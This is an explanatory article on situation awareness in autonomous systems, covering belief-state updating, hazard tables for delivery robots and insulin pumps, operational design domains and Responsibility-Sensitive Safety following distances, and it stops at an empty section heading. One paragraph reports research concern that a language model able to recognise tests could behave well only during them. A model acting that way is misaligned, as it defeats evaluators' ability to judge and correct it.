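# Situational awareness in autonomous systems: modelling the environment and weighing action against inaction

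## What it means for a machine to understand its situation

Situation awareness is what a person or machine knows about its surroundings and uses to decide how to act. It includes what is present, what that means for the task, and what will probably happen next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, developed the idea for pilots. Engineers now also apply it to autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones, delivery robots, some insulin pumps, and language-model agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account.

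An autonomous system has access to its environment only through sensors, stored maps or text. It uses these to build a model, which can be incomplete, out of date or wrong. A wrong model can lead the system to take a harmful action or to leave alone something it should have interrupted. These systems are difficult to design largely because doing nothing is not always the safe choice.

### From pilots to machines

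American fighter crews returning from the wars in Korea and Vietnam reportedly used "situational awareness" to describe what decided a dogfight, which was seeing the opponent's current move and anticipating the next one. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the term a formal definition in 1988, and her later model, still the most widely cited, has three levels. Perception is registering the relevant elements and their condition, such as an altimeter reading or another aircraft. Comprehension is working out what those elements together mean for the current goal, such as recognizing that the aircraft is descending too steeply for the terrain. Projection is predicting what will happen next, such as that the aircraft will be below a safe height within a minute. A pilot can read every instrument correctly and still fail at comprehension and projection.

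Critics have objected that the concept of situation awareness is circular. An investigator infers from a pilot's wrong response that the pilot had lost situation awareness, then cites that loss to explain the response. The objection is weaker for machines whose engineers can read out the stored estimate of the surroundings and compare it with a recording of what was there.

The transfer to machines was at first quite literal. Freedman and Adams (2007), in *The inherent components of unmanned vehicle situation awareness*, took a broadly adapted version of the human definition and applied it directly to unmanned vehicles, deriving the components a vehicle would need from those that people need. Eight years later Endsley herself, by then Chief Scientist of the Air Force, oversaw the US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which called for autonomous systems with a situation model of their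 own, "analogous to human situation awareness". The aim was to get away from brittle automation that works only under the conditions its designers foresaw. The model would fuse sensor inputs into comprehension and projection, represent its own uncertainty, and supply default values where data were missing. (A default is useful, but it is also a way for the model to be wrong when no sensor has failed.)

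The second reason was teamwork. A pilot and an autopilot receive different inputs and interpret them differently, so they can reach different assessments of the same moment. The US Air Force report gives the example of a pilot who wants to break off a landing and go around while the automation is still trying to land. Exchanging raw data would not settle such a conflict, because the two disagree about what the data mean and what will happen next. The analogy between human and machine understanding is one of function, so it does not require the machine to be conscious of anything.

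In research on language models, the nearly identical phrase "situational awareness" refers instead to a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including that it is a language model and whether its current input comes from a test or real use. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) and *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) use it in this sense. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen et al., 2024) lists it among the main risks of autonomous AI, beside deception and goal misalignment. The worry is that a model able to recognise a test could behave well only during tests. A system can have one kind of awareness without the other. An agent may know in detail what kind of model it is and still mistake a live database for a practice copy, while a delivery robot can track every object in a corridor without representing itself as software.

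### Sense, understand, decide, act

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), safety engineers at the University of York, describe an autonomous system as a cycle of four stages in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. The system first senses its environment through outward-facing sensors. It then understands, which here means combining the readings with prior information, such as a map, to produce a model of the environment. It uses the model to decide how to respond, then acts on the decision. The cycle then repeats because the environment has changed in the meantime. An older design from symbolic AI, called sense–plan–act in the book chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures*, also builds an internal world model from sensor data and uses it to plan, but the York version makes building the model a separate stage. Neither design has a separate stage for projection,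 Endsley's third level, so a designer has to include it in either the model or the comparison of options.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) concede in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that the line between understanding and deciding is sometimes hard to draw. They count detecting an object in a robot's path as understanding, and choosing to slow down or steer around it as deciding. Likewise, when a medical device classifies a patient's vital signs, that is understanding, and choosing whether to increase the medication is deciding. They add that a decision not to increase it can itself do harm by delaying treatment.

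The distinction matters because the two stages fail separately and need different fixes. In a conventional system, a human operator handles both stages or a programmer fixes the response in advance, so engineers have been able to treat bad decisions as a problem of training, procedures and supervision. The operator also deals with situations nobody anticipated. Osborne and colleagues argue that without an operator, the safety of decisions becomes a purely technical problem, and they found very few existing methods for solving it.

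### World state and belief state

The world state is how the environment actually is at a given moment, and the belief state is the system's stored estimate of it. "Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply a mental state.

In the simplest treatment both are yes-or-no values: the object is there or it is not, and the robot has registered it or has not. Decision theory works with something finer. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, a belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty and the subject of a classic paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The model specifies the probability $\Pr(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and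 the probability $\Pr(e|s')$ of receiving evidence $e$ in state $s'$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$:

$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(e|s') \sum_{s} \Pr(s'|s,a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts the state of the world after the action. The factor in front of it corrects that prediction using the new sensor readings.

Suppose a robot starts with a 10% probability that an object blocks the corridor. Its sensor detects a real object 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the corridor is clear. After one detection, the probability that an object is there rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. If the sensor instead reports that the corridor is clear, the probability falls to about 1%. To turn these probabilities into a decision to stop or continue, the designer has to set a threshold. A lower threshold reduces collisions but makes the robot stop more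 often when nothing is there.

A policy in this framework assigns an action to each belief state, and the best action is sometimes to gather more information. Common training methods can fail to teach this. The MIT textbook *Underactuated Robotics* describes a two-step method in which engineers first train a controller that has access to the true state, then train a second controller, which receives only observations, to imitate it. The first controller never needs to gather information, so the second has no examples of behaviour such as slowing down for a better look.

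### A robot meets an object in its path

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The York guidance (version 1.1, July 2026) is a method for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It is used to search for hazards within the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers have designed the system to operate safely and shown that it does.

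Hawkins and colleagues consider combinations of the world state, the belief state and the options at each point where the system must choose. Their worked example is a robot following a planned path that may have an object on it, for which they list nine of the combinations.

| What the robot does | Object there, robot has registered it | Object there, robot has not registered it | No object, none registered |
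|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at the same speed | Collision | Collision | Safe |
| Continues at reduced speed | Collision, less severe | Collision, less severe | not listed |
| Changes path | Safe | Not possible | not listed |
| Stops and waits | Possible obstruction hazard | Possible obstruction hazard | not listed |

If an object is in a robot's path and the robot drives on, it will hit the object whatever its belief state. Hawkins and colleagues therefore leave belief out of the hazardous scenario, which they describe only by what the system is doing, the relevant state of the environment and the decision. They treat a mistaken belief as a hypothesised cause.

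The right repair depends on whether the robot registered the danger. Osborne and colleagues analysed small robots that deliver packages in a university building, including the case of a blind corner with an object in the path. If the robot registers the danger but carries on, they require route planning that accounts for blind corners, a speed of 0.25 metres per second near them, and audible and visible alerts. If the robot does not register the danger, nothing would trigger those rules, so they require the building's management system to enforce the lower speed. This covers only permanent corners. If someone creates a temporary one by leaving a bag against a desk, the robot has to notice, perhaps with a depth camera, that it cannot see as far as usual from that spot.

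The SACE table never rates "stop and wait" as "safe", because a stationary robot may obstruct something whether or not it had a good reason to halt. Osborne and colleagues, all three of whom later worked on the SACE guidance, rate the same choice "safe but inefficient" when the danger is real. This small disagreement matters in practice because their method drops safe outcomes from further analysis. An analyst who rates waiting as safe will not go on to ask who might need to get past the robot in a fire, a question that SACE's more cautious rating leaves open.

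The published extract omits the case in which the robot detects an object that is not there. Osborne and colleagues include it, and find that driving on, slowing down and taking another route are all safe, though only through a software fault, while stopping is potentially unsafe because it may be sudden. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same problem on the road. A driverless car about to enter a roundabout wrongly detects a cyclist and stops, and the vehicle behind runs into it. They note that this would be less severe than hitting a real cyclist, which is a fair reason to tolerate some false alarms but not to treat them as harmless.

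A table like this lists hazards but not yet risks, because it contains no probabilities and its severities depend on details outside it. In the guidance's examples, a robot that drives into an adult may leave a bruise but could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor makes braking less effective. There is also little evidence so far that the method works. Osborne and colleagues obtained 32 safety requirements for their delivery robots, then ran an exhaustive conventional analysis of the same system, which came to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is encouraging evidence of efficiency, but it comes from the method's developers and covers one type of robot in a building they could control.

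### The insulin pump, and three kinds of inaction

An insulin pump shows the danger of inaction more clearly than the robot, whose options are all ways of moving or not moving. At each decision point, an autonomous pump can increase, decrease or maintain the infusion rate, or stop. Hawkins and colleagues consider a case in which the patient's blood sugar rises and the pump correctly registers the rise but maintains the rate. The pump's belief state matches the world state, so better sensors would not help. The fault lies wholly in the decision to maintain the rate, which may let the patient's blood sugar climb to an unsafe level.

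People call at least three different things "inaction", and they have different consequences.

One form of inaction is sending no new command, so that whatever is under way continues. A pump keeps infusing at the old rate, and a moving car drives on. This is inaction in the strict sense of not intervening in a process that is already running, and its safety depends entirely on what that process will lead to.

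Stopping is different from sending no command. A car at speed needs a deliberate command to stop, and stopping can itself cause a collision. For the insulin pump, "stop" and "maintain" are separate options, and "stop" cuts off the insulin altogether. People probably confuse stopping with sending no command because a machine at rest stays still when it receives no command. Engineers often choose a standstill as the fallback state, the state a system moves to when it cannot safely continue, but that design decision needs its own justification.

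In language models, the most familiar form of inaction is declining a task. If a user asks an agent to delete a folder and it refuses, the folder stays as it was, provided nothing else is under way, and the user loses whatever benefit the deletion would have brought. But a refusal can also mean that the agent sends no new command while an earlier one is still running. If the agent has already started a faulty script and then declines an instruction to halt it, the script keeps running.

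## What the model of the environment must contain

*The Safety of Autonomy* gives the example of a person driving from York to London, who starts with only a loose goal and fills in the details on the way. When a machine drives, a computer has to decide those details without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. Designers therefore have to choose in advance which features of the world the computer will represent.

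Before deployment, designers describe the conditions in which the system will work. They also decide what the system's running model will store and update during operation. The description might include wet roads in general, while the running model records whether a particular road is wet now.

### Describing the operating conditions

For road vehicles, the written description is the operational design domain. The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy and a format for it. As *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains, the standard covers vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only under defined conditions, such as a traffic jam. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its domain needs no definition. The standard has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions in which a vehicle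 is meant to operate, whether or not it can. For example, if a company wants to run a bus service all year but the bus's design domain excludes snow, snow is in the target domain only, and the company needs another bus when it snows.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes these taxonomies as trees, with general categories such as weather, road infrastructure and traffic participants at the top and more specific features on the lower branches. OpenODD, a machine-readable format described in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), starts from scenery, environment and dynamic objects. It also requires a rule for anything left unlisted. A restrictive definition excludes unlisted conditions, so if nobody thought to list flooded roads, the car must stay off them. A permissive definition would let it drive on them. The restrictive definition is safer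 only if the car can recognise that it has reached the edge of its domain.

Hawkins and colleagues use a broader term, operational domain model, for the equivalent description of any autonomous system. Two of them, Osborne and Hawkins, argue for the new term in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, which lists six published definitions of the operational design domain. One definition covers everything a car can be exposed to on the road and another covers only the conditions in which it can operate safely, so engineers working from these two would write very different documents.

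Developers would have to decide how much detail to include in the model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain model lists "walls" and "doors". Some sensors, including LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, cannot detect a translucent wall, so the model must also specify the material. The model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. But each added distinction multiplies the number of cases. Ten attributes with four possible values each give more than a million combinations.

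Osborne and Hawkins start with a rough division into moving and static objects, all of which the robot must detect to keep its distance, and add detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. "Moisture", for instance, is a single entry at first. It might later become water on the floor, if the tyres could slip, or droplets on a lens, if the chosen camera is sensitive to them. They decided against listing every conceivable object by type, size, clothing, colour, texture and opacity, because such a list would lead engineers to build recognition abilities that the robot may never need.

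Osborne and Hawkins tried the method on delivery robots at their university. Their analysis identified three objects that the chosen sensors would find difficult to detect: a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. They tested each sensor on all three in the laboratory, varying the level, angle and colour temperature of the light. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions. The domain model already included the building's lighting values, so the tests showed which combinations of lighting and sensor faults would take the robot outside the model. They also led to safety requirements for a minimum set of working sensors in the dark. This is a good result for the method, but as Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge, it comes from one application.

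### Scenarios, bystanders and a failed sensor

A list of attributes describes what may be present in the environment but not what happens there. Safety engineers therefore add operating scenarios, which are sequences of events with a starting point. For example, a robot in a corridor used by staff is a scene, and it becomes a scenario when the robot and a person approach the same right-angled corner from opposite directions.

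*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) systematically generates families of testable scenarios for road vehicles by combining the parameters of the domain with 21 driving behaviours. Hawkins and colleagues work through each scenario step by step, marking where the system must make a choice and where it needs information. They phrase each information need as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there an obstacle in the planned path?" These questions are a practical way to decide what goes into the running model, because it must contain the information needed to answer every one of them.

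Many of the questions have nothing to do with the task. A delivery robot's task involves a sender, a package and a recipient, but the robot will also meet visitors and other robots. An insulin pump will operate at a bedside alongside nurses and other medical devices. Hawkins and colleagues call these encounters non-mission interactions, and a designer who works only from the task description will miss them. Osborne and Hawkins's list of things that can happen while their robot follows a path includes several unrelated to the package, such as bad lighting, a forbidden door, a flat battery and becoming trapped between two objects.

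Their example of an airport shuttle shows why the domain, the scenarios and the system's abilities have to be analysed together. The shuttle carries passengers between a terminal and the car parks. If its front LiDAR fails, the severity of the failure depends on what the shuttle is doing. If it is parked at the terminal, the failure may cause only a delay. On an empty, straight road in daylight, its cameras may be good enough for it to continue slowly. If it is approaching a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain, the LiDAR may have been the only sensor able to detect someone stepping into the road. Neither an engineer nor the shuttle's software can rank these cases from the LiDAR failure alone. The software's running model must also include the crossing and the rain.

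### What the running model holds

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides an autonomous system's state into the World, which is everything outside the system, and the Self, which is the system's own hardware, software and knowledge.

Most obviously, the World contains objects and their states: each object's position, speed and, where it matters, type. In Sifakis's design, the system checks new information before storing it, for example by verifying that a pedestrian is in a plausible place. If something does not fit, the system either raises a warning or discards the data. A warning is usually better, because a system that discards an implausible but real observation, such as a person lying in a traffic lane, will drive as if the lane were clear.

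The model also has to distinguish empty space from space that no sensor has observed. Roboticists have used occupancy grids for this since the 1980s. A grid divides the surroundings into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing something. If a laser beam passes through a cell, the probability falls towards zero. A cell behind a parked van keeps its starting value, often 50%, because no beam has reached it. A model that stores only a list of detected objects loses this distinction, so a blind corner looks the same as open floor. In a grid, a cell can also be at 50% because two sensors have contradicted each other. Designers who want the system to respond differently to unobserved cells and contradictory readings must also record how often it has observed each cell.

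Each item also needs a time stamp. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second may be almost 3 metres from where a sensor found them two seconds ago, whereas a two-day-old record of a wall is probably still right. Sifakis describes a vehicle navigating by a map that is several years old. The vehicle can still drive, but it should recognise that the map is out of date and make updating it one of its goals. Observations of empty space also become less reliable over time. If a robot found a corridor clear ten minutes ago, the probability it assigns to an obstacle should have risen again since then.

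The model should represent the rules in force separately from physical limits. A concrete barrier makes it impossible for a car to continue, while a red light only forbids it. Sifakis separates the two because a system can break a rule, and may face a penalty for it, but cannot break a law of physics. The York robots had to stay out of stairways and toilets because the building's users wanted them to, which no sensor could have detected from the shape of the doorway. Similarly, a language-model agent may be technically able to delete a folder without having permission to do so.

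The Self includes battery charge, brakes, tyres, sensors, software faults and the load on board. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, also lists sensor health checks among the components of a self-driving car in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. A vehicle needs this information to interpret even a perfectly accurate picture of the road. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If worn tyres and a wet road reduce that to 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 24 metres. The car can then no longer stop in time for an obstacle 20 metres ahead, although its sensors may detect the same surroundings in both cases.

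Some dangers become apparent only when the World and the Self are considered together. In one of Osborne and Hawkins's examples, a robot can cope with a light level of 11 lux or less, roughly deep twilight, as long as its infrared camera works. If the camera and the lighting along its route both fail, the robot is effectively blind. A model that checks weather, lighting and hardware separately could record both failures without representing the danger they create together.

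### When the sensor detects nothing

The corridor robot shows how the system's knowledge of its own sensors affects its beliefs about the world. With the earlier figures (a 10% prior, a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate), Bayes' rule gives the following when the detector reports nothing:

$$\Pr(\text{object}\mid\text{no detection}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 1.2\%$$

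The first product is the probability that an object is there and the detector misses it. The second is the probability that the path is clear and the detector reports nothing.

Now suppose fog cuts the detection rate to 50% and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. The detector again reports nothing:

$$\Pr(\text{object}\mid\text{no detection in fog}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 5.5\%$$

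The sensor output is the same in both cases, but an object is nearly five times as likely in the second. A robot that does not account for the fog will still use 1.2%. If its designer programmed it to slow down whenever the probability exceeds 3%, it will wrongly continue at full speed. If something covers the sensor completely, the sensor will detect nothing whether or not an object is there, so the probability should stay at 10%.

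The robot can still do the calculation if it is unsure whether there is fog. If it estimates a 20% chance of fog, and fog does not affect how common objects are, the average detection rate is 82% and the answer is about 2.1%.

Looking again helps only when the errors are independent. Two independent failures to detect anything in clear air would bring the probability of an obstacle down to about 0.1%. But if the obstacle is a glass door and the sensor is a LiDAR, later looks will probably fail for the same reason as the first. A second type of sensor that can detect glass would give much better evidence. A software agent can make the same mistake when it searches for a file and gets no results. It may conclude that the file does not exist when the agent lacks permission to read the folder.

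*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a system for automated valet parking that includes this kind of correction. It uses hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, to find the operating conditions that matter most to the car's object detector. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with the uncertainty in the detector's data and model. While the car is operating, the network uses current observations of the environment to estimate how well the detector is likely to perform and how uncertain that estimate is. This is better than trusting a single accuracy figure from the laboratory, but the network can only correct for conditions that the hazard analysis identified.

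Osborne and Hawkins advise monitoring a camera's lens rather than the weather. Rain matters to the camera because it obscures the lens, and reliable devices already exist for detecting an obscured sensor, whereas forecasting rain at an exact location is much harder. Monitoring the lens would also catch obstruction by mud.

### Modelling causes

A model can predict well and still be wrong about what would happen if something changed. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a model that has learned to associate poor visibility with more collisions. This association is useful for forecasting, but safety engineers also need to know how the risk changes when visibility falls, a sensor degrades or the vehicle loses some of its abilities, and they may not be able to learn that from a correlation.

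A model trained only on past records can mistake a hazard for a safe condition. Suppose a fleet of shuttles halves its speed in fog, and its records show two near misses per 10,000 kilometres in clear weather and one in fog. A model trained on these records would associate fog with safety. If the operator then removed the speed reduction, near misses in fog would probably rise sharply. The model could not have predicted this from the records, because no shuttle had ever driven at full speed in fog.

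A structural causal model represents each quantity as a function of its direct causes and chance. In this example, visibility affects both the shuttle's speed and its detection rate, which together affect the number of near misses. To find out what a higher speed would do, an engineer removes the speed's dependence on visibility, sets it to the higher value and recalculates everything that depends on it. The engineer still needs to know from physics or tests how speed affects near misses in fog, but can at least see from the model that this is the missing information.

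*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the environment, the context and the system's internal condition into one model of this kind, in a form that software can check. The model would combine fixed constraints with probabilities and causal links. An engineer could then trace how a change in one place, such as reduced braking, affects safety requirements elsewhere. Zou and colleagues present the method as suitable for any domain, but they analyse hazards and derive requirements only in driving examples. These examples show that the method can express the relevant relationships, but not that vehicles built with it are safer. The method also depends on engineers drawing the right causal links. If nobody connects a wet floor to braking distance, the model will calculate the wrong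 distance without warning that it may be wrong.

### Why the list is never complete

Hawkins and colleagues accept that an open environment such as a city street has too many possible scenarios for anyone to list. Which features of the environment are relevant also depends on the system's design, so replacing a camera with a LiDAR can make the transparency of a door important. The environment changes too, as new kinds of vehicle appear on the road and people find new uses for a corridor.

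Their guidance recommends that a range of experienced people review the scenarios, and that developers compare them with data from systems already in use. Both checks find omissions, but neither can show that the list of scenarios is complete. If a vehicle has 10,000 independent encounters and all of them fit the list, the rate of unlisted encounters could be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that future conditions will resemble those in which the developers collected the data.

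Osborne and Hawkins argue that the domain model needs only as much detail as the task requires, while the safety analysis must always be complete. But the analysis takes the domain model as its input, so it probably cannot meet that standard. Their method shows where an existing entry needs more detail, as it did with the office furniture, but it is much less able to reveal a missing entry that nobody involved has thought of.

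Bayes' rule cannot correct for a possibility that the designers left out of the model. It only shifts probability among the possibilities in the model, so an omitted one stays at zero whatever the evidence. A robot whose model contains only "clear corridor" and "person in corridor" will interpret every reading as one or the other, and may assign a very high probability to the wrong one.

One partial remedy is to include a general category for anything solid that the system cannot identify. Osborne and Hawkins's initial rule, that the robot must detect objects and keep its distance without necessarily classifying them, works this way. It would protect a piano or a sleeping dog even if neither appeared in the domain model, as long as the sensors could detect them. It would not help with an open hatch, where the danger is the missing floor.

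## Predicting what people and other systems will do

A car's sensors can measure a pedestrian's position and speed accurately without revealing whether she is about to step into the road. Predicting what will happen next (projection, the third level of situation awareness) is harder with people than with most objects because people have plans and may change them when they see the car.

Engineers model other road users in three main ways. They set bounds on what a person or vehicle may reasonably do, forecast the most probable paths, or model how others will react to the system's own moves. A single vehicle can combine these methods, for instance by using forecasts to plan a route and then checking the plan against the bounds.

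| Model | What it takes in | What it puts out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Present position and speed, with limits on braking, acceleration and turning | Every movement within the limits | Someone exceeds a limit, or the limits are so wide that the car can hardly move |
| Forecasts | Recent positions, type of road user, usually a map | Several possible paths, each with a probability | Rare behaviour, a wrong classification, or people who respond to the car |
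| Reaction-aware models | The system's own planned moves and an estimate of what the other person wants | A predicted response to each planned move | The person has not noticed the car, or wants something else |

### Bounds on reasonable behaviour

IEEE 2846 is an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard for automated road vehicles. In an overview, IEEE (2022) asks whether a driver passing a pedestrian would allow for her suddenly jumping into the road. Drivers usually rely on experience to judge what is reasonably foreseeable, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

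The standard describes common scenarios and lists the quantities that a designer must assume limits for in each one. When a car follows another vehicle, the quantity is how hard that vehicle may brake. At a junction where a bus or building blocks the view, the quantities include the acceleration of road users the car cannot yet detect. From these limits and a road user's current state, engineers can calculate a reachable set, which is everywhere the person or vehicle could be after a given time.

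Designers still have to choose the numbers. The studies that IEEE cites give average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second for people crossing at intersections, but one gives a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for someone running. A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's lane, walking at a brisk 1.8 metres per second, reaches it in 1.7 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 23 metres in that time. At 12.4 metres per second, the pedestrian reaches the lane in a quarter of a second, and the car travels about 3 metres. A car that allowed for everyone on the pavement to run that fast could hardly drive past people near the road.

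Measurements of real traffic can provide the numbers needed to predict how road users will behave. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, covering 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car as the automated vehicle, found the scenarios it took part in, and stored the largest value of each quantity measured. Across 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the lead vehicle was 2.0 metres per second squared.

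That figure is much too low to use as a safety limit. German rules for automated vehicles allow a designer to assume that a vehicle ahead will brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, five times that figure. The recordings probably contain no emergency stop by a lead vehicle. Even if all 328 cases were independent, harder braking could occur in as many as 1 case in 110, at 95% confidence. The sample for pedestrians walking ahead of a car had only three cases, and Certad and colleagues warn that it may not be representative.

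### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. The car cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it, so a rule requiring absolute safety would prevent it from driving at all. The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, instead proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which an automated car must never cause a collision and must leave room for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm other people.

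"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for a proof of safety because test driving would take too long. It estimates that showing a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

The first RSS rule is not to hit someone from behind. To find the distance this requires, suppose the front car, travelling at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at its assumed maximum rate $b_f$. In the worst case, the rear car, travelling at speed $v_r$, accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$, then brakes at its guaranteed rate $b_r$ until it stops.

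During the response time the rear car travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. A car braking at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops, so the rear car needs a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$. The front car travels $v_f^2/2b_f$. The gap at the start must cover the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

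The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to brake, because once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car's maximum acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, its guaranteed braking is 4 and the front car's maximum braking is 8. Then:

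$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

If worn tyres or a wet road reduce the rear car's guaranteed braking to 3 metres per second squared, its braking distance rises from 57.8 to 77 metres and the safe gap to about 62 metres. If the wet road also reduced the front car's maximum braking in the same proportion, from 8 to 6 metres per second squared, the safe gap would be 54 metres. But it isn't safe to rely on this smaller gap, because the front car may have better tyres.

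RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. After the response time, the rear car must brake at least at its guaranteed rate until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, and no collision can happen until the gap becomes unsafe. The required response then brings the car back to a safe gap or to a standstill without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next unsafe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof for movement along the lane, using a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step.

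In heavier traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its own acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one. This keeps the calculation manageable, and it is one reason RSS does not also require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, which could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

### The trouble with fixed limits

The main criticism of fixed limits is that a value low enough for normal traffic may be too low to be safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this problem themselves. The rear car cannot determine exactly how hard the front car can brake, and if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies. With the 43-metre gap, a front car that brakes at 10 instead of 8 metres per second squared could be hit at about 6 metres per second, or 23 kilometres per hour.

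Raising the limit makes the car more defensive. At the German figure of 10, the safe gap in the example is 48 metres. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and stay 68 metres behind. Other drivers would probably keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set reasonable values, which can differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry roads and ice. A later recommended practice, IEEE 3321, partly addresses the objection that the values are fixed. According to IEEE (2024), it covers ways to choose limits for a particular context and update them as a scene unfolds. A car could assume a lower running speed for an adult standing at a bus stop than for a child chasing a ball. This would reduce unnecessary caution, but the limits would then depend on whether the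 car recognised the child and the ball.

Choosing the values also requires judging how much risk people should accept from one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving in RSS depends on what a particular society accepts. Measuring how often drivers brake hard does not establish how often a collision is tolerable.

The car's own model can also be wrong, and the IEEE working group puts errors of perception and prediction outside the scope of IEEE 2846. If a sensor overestimates the gap by 10 metres, a car that keeps an apparent 43 metres is really keeping 33, and the proof no longer applies. A designer needs to add a margin for sensor error before applying the formula.

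### Forecasting paths and intentions

Bounds on possible movements don't show which movements are likely, although most people on a pavement stay there. A forecaster estimates how probable each movement is. Engineers now commonly use neural networks for this, training them on recorded traffic to give a high probability to the paths people took. Some forecasters also estimate intentions, such as whether a driver means to turn left, because two cars with the same position and speed may be going to different places.

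Researchers usually measure accuracy by displacement error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions, either averaged over the whole forecast or taken at the final position. A common version scores only the closest of six predicted paths, which can make a forecast look more useful than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives an oncoming car an 80% chance of going straight and a 5% chance of turning across the road, and the car turns. If the predicted turn was within half a metre of the car's actual path, the forecast is scored as only half a metre off. But a planner that relied on the most probable path would have driven into the car.

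A forecaster can also have high average accuracy and still fail in the cases that matter most. If 1 pedestrian in 100 steps off the kerb, a forecaster that always predicts that people will stay on the pavement is right 99% of the time but wrong about every person the car needs to avoid. Engineers therefore have to test rare behaviour separately, and check that events the forecaster gives a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time.

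Another limitation of recorded traffic is that the people in it were responding to human drivers. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always give way, more of them may step into the road, and a forecaster trained on the old recordings will underestimate how many.

When the other road user is a machine, it may be able to announce its plans. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes SymAware, a European research project on situation awareness among several autonomous agents. In its design, an agent learns another's intentions either from messages or by observing what the other agent does. The project plans to test the approach in simulations of drone traffic over cities and of automated road vehicles. Messages could reduce guesswork, but a drone with a failing motor may be unable to follow the route it has announced, so the others would still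 need to observe it.

### The crash in Tempe

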